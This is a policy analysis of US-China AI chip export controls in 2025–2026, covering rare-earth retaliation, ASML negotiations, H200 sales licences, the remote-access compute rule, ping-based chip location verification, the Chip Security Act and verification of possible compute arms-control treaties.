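China can respond by restricting supplies that other countries need. It makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in many weapons, including in drone motors and missile fins. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and some foreign car factories soon ran short. That October it announced much wider rules that would have covered goods made abroad, as the American foreign direct product rule does, and would in principle have denied licences for exports to foreign military users.

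The pressure worked, at least for a time. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October 2025, China suspended its new rules for a year, and in return the United States suspended its weeks-old restrictions on the subsidiaries of listed organisations. Bresnick goes further and attributes the Trump administration's whole technology détente with China to its alarm over rare earths. There were other motives, such as revenue from chip sales, but the suspension is a clear case of the United States giving up an export control to get relief from a Chinese one.

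China can restrict military equipment more directly through drone parts than the United States can through AI chips. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, a large American drone maker, over sales to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main source of batteries and had to ration them to one per drone. A shortage of motors or batteries can stop production of a cheap drone, which American controls on AI accelerators cannot do, so China may have the stronger lever over this kind of weapon.

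China's restrictions on magnet exports have the same weakness as American chip controls, because they encourage the other side to find new suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, to help it build a magnet factory. But new mines and factories take years to build, while a government can withdraw a chip control in a day. As long as the shortage lasts, every American administration will have to weigh the military benefit of a tighter chip rule against the loss of Chinese magnets.

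### Allies who hesitate

ASML is the best available test of whether controlling a bottleneck gives a country power. Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials for *Challenges to Chokepoints* about their 2022–2024 negotiations over sales of ASML's machines to China, and concluded that ASML on its own gave the Dutch government little leverage over Washington.

At first glance, the Dutch seem to have used their position well. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own equipment makers first, partly to persuade its allies that it would share the cost. The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but the Netherlands did not impose controls until June. In September it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping some restricted machines until January 2024.

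But none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. Washington could have applied the foreign direct product rule to ASML from the start, an option one official called a "pistol on the table", but the Biden administration mostly held back because it valued its alliances. The Dutch also could not credibly threaten to cut off the United States, since ASML makes its extreme ultraviolet machines under an American licence and gets their light source from a subsidiary in San Diego. Dylan argues that a middle power needs an irreplaceable asset whose loss would hurt the larger country more than the smaller one, and that it must also be able to withstand escalation.

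China gained from the delay in restricting chipmaking machines. ASML reportedly shipped it 21 deep ultraviolet machines in October 2023 and another 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales of immersion machines, the more advanced deep ultraviolet type, rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. The Dutch government revoked the licences for two of the newest models in January 2024 but did not match the American limits on slightly older ones until September 2024, almost two years after the first American rule. Several former American officials told Dylan that they should have moved faster.

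The consequences will last, because a machine that arrived in 2023 can print chips well into the 2030s. Some of Huawei's present output may depend on machines that arrived during this period of hesitation. The interviews suggest that Washington can usually get its way with the Netherlands if it is willing to accept the diplomatic consequences, but that there is a limit to how often it can do so. Some officials worried that if the United States used its legal reach too freely, allied companies would redesign their products without American parts, and the rule would no longer apply to them.

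### The H200 decision

The most serious threat to the controls in 2026 came from the US government, which had created them. It decided to allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) later showed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved more than 879,000. Huawei expected to make fewer of its newest chips than that in the whole year, and the H200 is a better chip.

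The approved buyers included some of the companies whose models the PLA wants. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 43,000 for Baidu. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, although some buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Being on the list does not by itself make exports to a company illegal.

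The licence conditions forbid giving the chips to prohibited military users, but they do not clearly cover a model that a civilian company trains on the chips and later releases. Alibaba develops Qwen, one of the two models that the PLA laboratory wanted to run on its sixteen H100s. Alibaba could obey every condition and still train and release a better version of Qwen, which the PLA could then download.

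Many of the approved chips never reached Chinese data centres because Beijing kept them out. The tables the committee released, which date from May, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China admitted its first H200s in August, case by case, and required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November, around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

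The figures are hard to reconcile, because at an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, far fewer than 600,000. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the stockpile estimate, which came from unnamed people, is too high. Either way, Chinese import policy did more than American export policy to keep licensed H200s out of China for much of 2026, and Beijing can change its policy at any time.

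Later evidence supports Gupta and Reddie's view that security policy was turning into commercial bargaining. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster. This pressure suggests that what the PLA might do with the chips was not the main concern.

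Huang also made a strategic argument for the sales, saying they would preserve American leadership and keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. If he was right, selling the H200 could have protected a lever that Washington might want later. Beijing's import restrictions are strong evidence against his argument, at least for a chip one generation behind the best. Beijing was willing to leave several hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong, which indicates that it did not want to stay dependent.

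Members of both parties in Congress then called for tighter controls, and the administration added new restrictions in November. But by April Congress had passed none of the dozens of bills on the subject, so the president and the Commerce Department still decide most of the rules. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington tightened its rules, loosened them twice and then tightened them again. Neither American allies nor Chinese buyers can plan around a policy that changes so often, and allies may reasonably ask why their companies should give up sales that Nvidia is allowed to make.

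### Buying time or speeding up substitution

Critics argue that the controls push China to become self-sufficient in chips sooner. CSIS finds that the controls can delay Chinese AI but not decisively block it, and that Beijing has used them to justify large investments in domestic chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. Once those companies can supply the PLA, the United States will have lost chip sales to China as well as this means of slowing its military AI.

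Bresnick replies that China made this choice long ago. Its leaders identified chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and have spent tens of billions of dollars on the problem. They now tell data centres to buy over half their chips from Chinese producers, and tell chip factories to buy half their tools domestically, while companies keep using American hardware where they can. On this view, relaxing the controls would make the wait for substitutes easier without slowing the search for them, because Beijing knows that Washington could cut off supplies again.

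The events of 2026 are the closest thing to a test, and they support Bresnick's view. If American restrictions were driving China to replace American chips, the offer of several hundred thousand H200s should have weakened that effort. But Beijing held most of them back, even though its own companies were short of computing power. The test is imperfect because the offer came after three years of restrictions, and China might have been less determined to replace American chips if Washington had never withheld them. The controls did not create China's policy, but they may well have strengthened it, and lifting them now would not reverse that effect.

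How long the remaining advantage lasts depends mostly on chipmaking. Chinese companies have improved at making high-bandwidth memory and older types of chip, and more factories would raise Huawei's output. But matching American production would probably require lithography machines that China cannot yet buy or build. That is a good reason to protect the controls on equipment even if controls on particular chips become negotiable.

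Bresnick calls the controls a delaying tactic and wants the United States to use the time to harden its forces against AI-enabled surveillance and experiment with AI in its own operations. Armed forces often take years to replace equipment and retrain people, so a lead of a few months in language models is too short for most of that work, while a lead of several years in chipmaking would allow much more of it.

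## Can chips and rented computing be monitored after the sale?

Officials decide on an export licence before a chip leaves the country. Once it arrives, the buyer can move it, resell it or rent it out by the hour, and the government that approved the sale may never know. The United States is trying to address this with a November 2026 rule on rented computing and a bill before Congress that would require checks on where exported chips are.

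### Why renting escaped the controls

A company that rents computing power sends data and instructions to a distant data centre and gets results back, but the chips don't move. From 2009 on, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore treated rented computing capacity, like access to cloud software, as outside export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

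The controls on shipments became much stricter in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates a requirement, dating from November 2023, that exporters have a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to another country. A Chinese company could not freely import H100s for its own data centre in Japan, but it could rent the same chips from a Japanese company there.

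Renting chips is nearly as useful as owning them for training a model. Renting suits the PLA less well, because a military unit would have to send its data abroad to a provider that can cut off its access. The Chinese companies whose models the PLA adopts have less reason to worry about this, so rented chips probably help the PLA mainly through those companies.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of this gap by adding a licence requirement for supplying the chips, without redefining renting as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In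 American export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 5,000 H200s for Japanese customers and a year later agrees to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator now needs an American licence even though no chip has moved, and even if it bought the chips from someone other than the original exporter.

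"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, as Morrison Foerster explains. The total counts chips at one data centre or across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one site. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

At 30% of their peak speed, 760 H200s would take about 14 years to train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP, but they could train a very useful model much sooner. DeepSeek reported that the main training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H200s. At that rate, 760 H200s could repeat the run in roughly five months.

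Many military uses need far fewer chips. The language model for 10,000 headquarters analysts would use less than a third of the allowance, even on the less efficient assumption. Northwestern Polytechnical University's two contracts for access to H200 servers would come to 16 chips if each covered one server, or about 2% of the threshold. The rule can therefore obstruct large training runs, which BIS emphasises, but it does not restrict small military rentals. A customer could also split a larger order among unconnected providers. This would make training one large model slow and awkward, but many copies of a finished model can easily run on separate sites.

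BIS announced the rule in mid-November, and it took effect when it was published on 19 November. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences, but the rule itself gives the 90 days to data centres that were already providing significant compute to the companies in question. These data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day clause covers some shipments already on their way. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

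American power over a foreign data centre comes from the threat of future restrictions. BIS cannot easily take back chips already in Japan, but it can stop the operator from getting the next generation. That should matter a great deal to a large cloud company and very little to a shell company that never planned to buy again. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the government's legal claims about older deals contestable.

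The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whoever the final customer is, and American-owned buyers are exempt only if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department can add other countries. BIS also warns that it may consider import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. Data centres bring these countries investment, so without such a threat their governments would have little reason to check closely who rents the chips.

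The foundry provisions address a similar problem one step earlier, since a chipmaker may not know who is behind the company that sends it a design, as with Huawei's alleged orders from TSMC. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* reports that the transistor limit for packagers' checks was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The November rule closes some of these routes to designers in places that need a licence for advanced chips, so officials will decide on more of their orders.

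### What a cloud provider can see

All of this depends on data centres knowing their customers. These checks are modelled on those in banking. The provider establishes who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, called for checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

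Providers also have records of how customers use the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the types of chip, hours used, network layout and power drawn, all of which providers already collect for billing. Software has used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But those tests involved cooperative users, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work.

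Even perfect classification of this kind would not identify a military user. Unless the provider inspects the images, a detector that finds warships in satellite images looks much like one that counts container ships. The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, has the same problem. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips for its recommendations and use some of them at night to train a language model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that the exemption comes with reporting and due-diligence conditions, and enforcement will depend mostly on them.

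A military user can hide behind a civilian front in two ways. One is a company registered in, say, Singapore that conceals its Chinese owner. Good ownership checks can catch this, but they take effort. C4ADS (2026) had to map the corporate structure behind a single importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips to show who owned it. The other is a genuine Chinese company that rents chips for its own business and also works for the PLA. A Malaysian company renting out the chips has no way of seeing that military contract, which is in China.

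For large rentals, the November rule avoids the second problem by covering every company based in China, as the 2022 controls on shipments did. BIS still has to make the judgement, however, because it reviews the applications case by case. The conditions on H200 sales are weaker because they rely on a Chinese company to turn away its own country's army.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Enforcement after a sale can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. According to the Justice and Commerce departments, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after it noticed possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes reports that in November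 2026 House Democrats were still asking whether anyone had halted the inquiry.

Each step depended on someone else's cooperation. Nvidia could stop new sales immediately, but the earlier chips had already been delivered. The American agents needed the Singaporean authorities to get them into the building. An inspection also shows only what is there that day, and the public account does not indicate that the investigators had a continuous record of where the chips were. Supporters of location verification want to create such a record.

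### Timing a signal to locate a chip

American authorities have already hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A smuggler who finds the tracker can throw it away. Location verification avoids this by making the chip itself answer a timed signal, or ping:

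1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, to be sure that the right chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.
4. Because no signal travels faster than light, this time limits how far away the chip can be.

The signal has to go there and back, so the limit is

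maximum distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

If an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, just across the strait from Singapore, a server in Singapore can time the chip's replies to check that it has not been moved to China. If the chip replies within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 600 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Singapore, and even light would need almost 13 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

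A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the network is busy and the answer takes 15 milliseconds, the maximum possible distance grows to 2,250 km, which includes Hainan even if the chip has never left Johor. Regulators would therefore need landmarks fairly close to the data centres and use the fastest of many replies. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is usually well below the maximum.

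This asymmetry makes the method hard to cheat. A smuggler could install a computer in Johor that passes the signal on to a chip in China, but the added delay would make the chip seem further away. To make it seem nearer, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key and put it in a device near the landmark. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite positioning is easier to fake and that its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre.

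Location verification for chips appears to be close to ready. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and the representatives put nothing in writing.

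### What location checks would add

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) is the most careful assessment so far. It compares the available monitoring methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections did best, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and a scheme in which owners mail in chips for examination. Inspections cost more as the number of chips grows, so the paper recommends pings for routine checks and inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

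CSET expects such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial", but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. A reseller who has sold a chip to a smuggler is unlikely to report it missing, so CSET wants a single body to track where every chip is supposed to be, and a certified third party, rather than the chip's maker or owner, to run the servers.

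A ping cannot show who is using the chip. If a front company for the PLA rents a chip in Johor, the chip will pass every location check because it is where it should be. Customer checks cover who rents a chip, not where it is, so they don't help once someone has carried one into China. A government that wants to prevent both kinds of evasion needs both tools, though neither would have kept cheap Jetson boards out of Russian weapons.

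### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. The department could accept on-site audits or companies' own statements instead of pings. These options differ greatly in strength, and company statements are weak evidence because a smuggler would write much the same thing as an honest company.

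Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is a good one, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips for the day. The department could fix this in its regulations.

By early December, Congress was close to passing the bill but had not yet done so. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach this bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The negotiated text, released on 8 December, includes all three, according to the Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport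 till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), but both chambers still had to vote on it. If the final law keeps the one-year deadline, the first compulsory checks may not begin until late 2027, and they would apply only to chips exported from then on, not to the many already abroad.

### Mechanisms that exist and mechanisms on paper

Location is the simplest thing a chip could report. Other on-chip mechanisms, built into the chip or its firmware, would count how much computing the chip does or stop it from working without permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms by how ready they are and finds that the most powerful ones are the least mature. The table combines some of its ratings with the evidence on location checks. The first three mechanisms work at the data-centre level, and the rest on the chip.

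| Mechanism | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' usage and billing records | In use | Cover only that provider's machines |
| Power metering of a site | In use for rough detection | Cannot tell AI from weather simulation |
| Software that recognises AI training | Works with cooperative users | Little testing against disguise |
| Performance counters | Built into the H100 | Owners can get at them through the firmware |
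| Timed location check | Demonstrated on H100s | An offline chip does not reply |
| Metering that enforces a licensed limit | Proposal without a working prototype | Years of development |
| Separate guard processor in a sealed case | Proposal | May slow the chip, and is a single point of failure |
| Cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model | Among the least mature | Not ready for enforcement |

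In one metering proposal, the manufacturer scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates, and the chip needs a new signed licence when the allowance runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them together would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The blocks would fit easily, but they are difficult to protect because the owner has physical possession of the chip and can attack them for as long as it likes.

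Adapting the counters that already exist would be cheaper, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying their readings. According to one estimate in the same paper, developing a full system would take 18 months to four years, and deploying it widely would take four years more. If work began now, most chips in use would not have such a mechanism until sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then Chinese factories may be supplying many more of the chips the PLA needs.

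Nvidia already sells a tool called Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, that lets customers monitor their chips across several sites and could indicate which country a chip is in, but a smuggler has no reason to use it. Engineers interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* suggest having machines confirm that the machines usually near them are still present. A thief would then have to move the whole group together, though a front company that bought an entire cluster could do this.

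### Privacy, law and trust

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the monitoring and how the information collected would be protected. They note that in 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and the FBI found another way in before a court settled whether it could compel Apple to help. The three writers would limit on-chip tools to collecting a few kinds of information, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold or snapshots of the model's weights. Many developers would find the snapshots alarming, because the weights are their most valuable asset.

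A location ping collects much less than metering. It gives a maximum distance and no information about the data on the chip, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The privacy objection is therefore fairly weak against location checks and much stronger against metering. An allied army might still not want a foreign company to know even the rough location of its computers. The Chip Security Act's audit option would suit that army, whose computers may have no outside connection anyway.

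The legal problems are mostly about consent. Shao (2026), in a law journal note, considers location verification under American export law, the CHIPS Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A company could risk breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by pinging a machine it has already sold, but it can address that risk by making the buyer's agreement a condition of the sale. Chips that customers already own are harder to cover, since a firmware update that adds tracking would change the terms after they had paid.

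Loss of trust may be the most serious drawback of building controls into chips. CSIS questions whether global buyers would remain confident in American technology with such controls, and Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The bill partly addresses this concern. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the text does not require any mechanism that could impair a chip, such as a kill switch or a block on use outside a given area. The fund campaigns for the bill, but it quotes the clause accurately enough to establish what the bill requires.

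Buyers may doubt that the restraint will last. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate, and to prove that it has one before it can connect. That would give Washington something very close to an off switch and make the lever far stronger, because the government could stop a breach as well as detect it. A foreign defence ministry that expected such a law would have good reason to buy its accelerators elsewhere. China already cites security fears when it discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's.

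### Owners that a state protects

The PLA could defeat location checks by keeping its chips offline, as armed forces often do anyway. When a chip doesn't respond, the server's operator can't tell whether it is in a PLA laboratory, in storage or broken. China could also have state laboratories try to extract the keys, which few smugglers could afford to do.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that, to counter states, designers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than unbreakable hardware. Tamper-evident hardware would suit a treaty with inspections, but it adds little to export controls because American inspectors will not get to examine chips in a PLA data centre.

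When a chip stops replying to checks, that is still useful evidence about the people who handled it earlier. If a Malaysian company buys 1,000 accelerators and 700 of them stop replying within a month, officials know which company to inspect and whose next order to refuse. Most of the resellers, cloud companies and front companies between Nvidia and the PLA would lose money if they were cut off, so the checks could make them more careful. This would probably reduce the number of chips that reach China, but the supply of the few dozen that a military laboratory needs would be the last to stop.

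## Could rival states limit each other's military computing and check compliance?

American inspectors could enter a PLA data centre only if China agreed, and China would want the same access to American ones. Such a deal would be arms control, in which rivals accept limits on their own forces in return for limits on the other side's. No states have negotiated an arms control agreement for computing power, but researchers have worked out in some detail how states could check compliance with one. Most of these designs target the largest AI models, whoever trains them, and fit military AI less well.

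### A limit on military AI alone

Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting compute only in military AI. States would build a shared system to monitor how much compute each uses to develop military AI, much as they already monitor nuclear material. They could then agree on caps if research showed that more compute brings more risk. They would also have to agree which parts of a system (its weights, code, training data or logs) inspectors may see. Fujimoto and Benz prefer this narrow limit because limits on all advanced AI could hold back civilian innovation, intrude on privacy and concentrate power.

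A cap on military compute would be hard to enforce because military and civilian AI can use the same hardware. A data centre can train a shopping assistant one week and a targeting model the next. If the PLA reached its cap, a civilian company could do the training instead. The PLA already adopts models that DeepSeek and Alibaba develop for ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to check civilian data centres too, making the proposal much less appealing.

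*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two ways around this. States might rely on their intelligence services to find every important military site, so that civilian sites need no inspection, but the paper acknowledges that some dangerous military uses may not require an easily detectable site. Alternatively, devices attached to the chips could recognise forbidden work and block it. The paper's most speculative example is a device that locks itself when it detects that it is operating a military drone, though a state at war is unlikely to fit its drones with one.

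Military sites are also where states least want a rival's inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, because inspectors there could learn other secrets. That is sensible for a treaty on civilian AI, but under a treaty on military AI, armies would have to move some of their most sensitive computing out of guarded bases so that their main rival could inspect it.

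### Declaring sites and tracking new chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to whether each side can check that the other reported its large-scale computing truthfully and in full. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a violation must be to go undetected.

Each state would begin by declaring who owns its large clusters, where they are and what they run. Locations are easier to disclose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A full account of what the chips run would include model weights and training code, which are far more sensitive. Baker and colleagues therefore want this material checked on computers that both sides have secured, which would release little more than the result.

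A declaration is only useful if other states can tell when it leaves something out. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the others are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, still enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

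Inspectors would then follow every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared site. This is probably the most workable step, because few factories are involved and nobody could currently hide one that makes the best chips. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the treaty would require the factory to stop production. Political agreement would be harder, because China would have to open SMIC's factories to Americans and would want its own inspectors in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

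### How small a site can anyone find?

Finding undeclared sites depends heavily on electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the rest of the server adds about 575 watts per chip. With a share of the networking and storage, 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator is a reasonable round figure:

100,000 accelerators × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

1,000 accelerators × 1.4 kW = 1.4 MW

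The larger site would use half the 280 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus, xAI's supercomputer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants that need similar amounts of power. A site that draws 1.4 megawatts is much harder to spot.

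The table combines this calculation with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how each size of site looks from outside. The last column assumes H100s running at 30% of their peak speed.

| Accelerators | Power | Appearance if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Very large site with heavy power lines | About 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on a building of its size | About a year |
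| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | About 10 years |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | About a century |

Satellite images seem to become unreliable for finding data centres below around 10 megawatts, or roughly 7,000 accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software found every data centre above that size in its sample of images and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records would help only if the other state handed them over, and a 0.1-megawatt data centre would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

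A state that tried to hide a site could hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators, although the largest would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 accelerators under the sea, but satellites would probably detect the construction. Hiding them in an ordinary industrial building would be easier, because deliveries and staff there attract no attention, but they would still need 140 megawatts of power.

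These limits matter a great deal for military AI because a thousand accelerators would be nearly useless for training one of the largest models but could run a language model for more than 40,000 headquarters analysts, even on the less efficient assumption used earlier. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty would monitor clusters of sixteen or more H100s. One PLA laboratory asked for that number in 2025. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, which is too little for a satellite to detect.

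### Inspecting a site and telling training from running

Physical inspection needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as ready for use. Inspectors could count chips, check seals and install cameras. To learn what the chips do between visits, they would need equipment on site, such as devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, or meters that record their power use. The host would suspect that this equipment was being used to spy, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple design, watch the equipment being made and take apart randomly chosen units. Close monitoring might require millions of devices, one for every chip.

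Inspectors could then test a declaration by rerunning random segments of a training run on computers they trust and checking whether the results match. They could also compare the power the chips used with the work the owner declared, since undeclared work would use extra power. Either method could miss violations, because owners might fake records of training that never took place and power readings have a margin of error. If the margin were 2% at a site with 10,000 accelerators, the owner could hide the work of 200 of them, nearly enough to run the language model that serves 10,000 analysts.

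Many treaty designs would ban the largest training runs but let people keep using finished models, so they also depend on telling whether a computer is training a model or running one. Software can already do this when users cooperate. But an army benefits from AI mostly by running models, which such a treaty would allow.

Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. One rule they list that states might check would limit specialised military models, perhaps by restricting weapons data in training, but they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. For large-scale work, they are fairly optimistic that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, data taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage.

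Only the last three could start soon, and they work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited more than 1,200 on Gemini. An army can use a smaller, carefully vetted team and punish leaks harshly, so these methods would probably work less well against it. A state that wants to cheat also needs to defeat only the weakest part of the scheme, which for military AI is likely to be the search for small sites.

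### Nuclear and biological precedents

Nuclear arms control shows that states can verify that a rival they deeply distrust is complying with a treaty when the treaty limits objects that inspectors can count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors could identify the missile this way without learning the warhead's design, but AI verification has no equally simple test.

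Advanced chips resemble nuclear material in being expensive, countable and made in few places. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they give off no radiation that a border guard could detect. Model weights can also be copied, unlike uranium. The bigger difference for armies is that a chip can be switched to another purpose within the hour. A rival can learn most of what it needs to know by counting nuclear warheads, because they have only one purpose, but it learns little from counting chips unless someone also monitors the work they do.

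The nuclear precedent also gives little reason to expect that rival states will want limits. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the United States tried to preserve its lead early in the Cold War, and arms control followed only after the Soviet Union had closed most of the gap and new weapons had made both sides less secure. American companies now produce far more computing capacity than Chinese ones. An equal cap would erase much of that lead, while a cap that preserved it would keep China in second place. Neither government has an obvious reason to accept the other's preferred terms, though a narrower gap or a frightening accident could change that. Nuclear arms control has itself weakened, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

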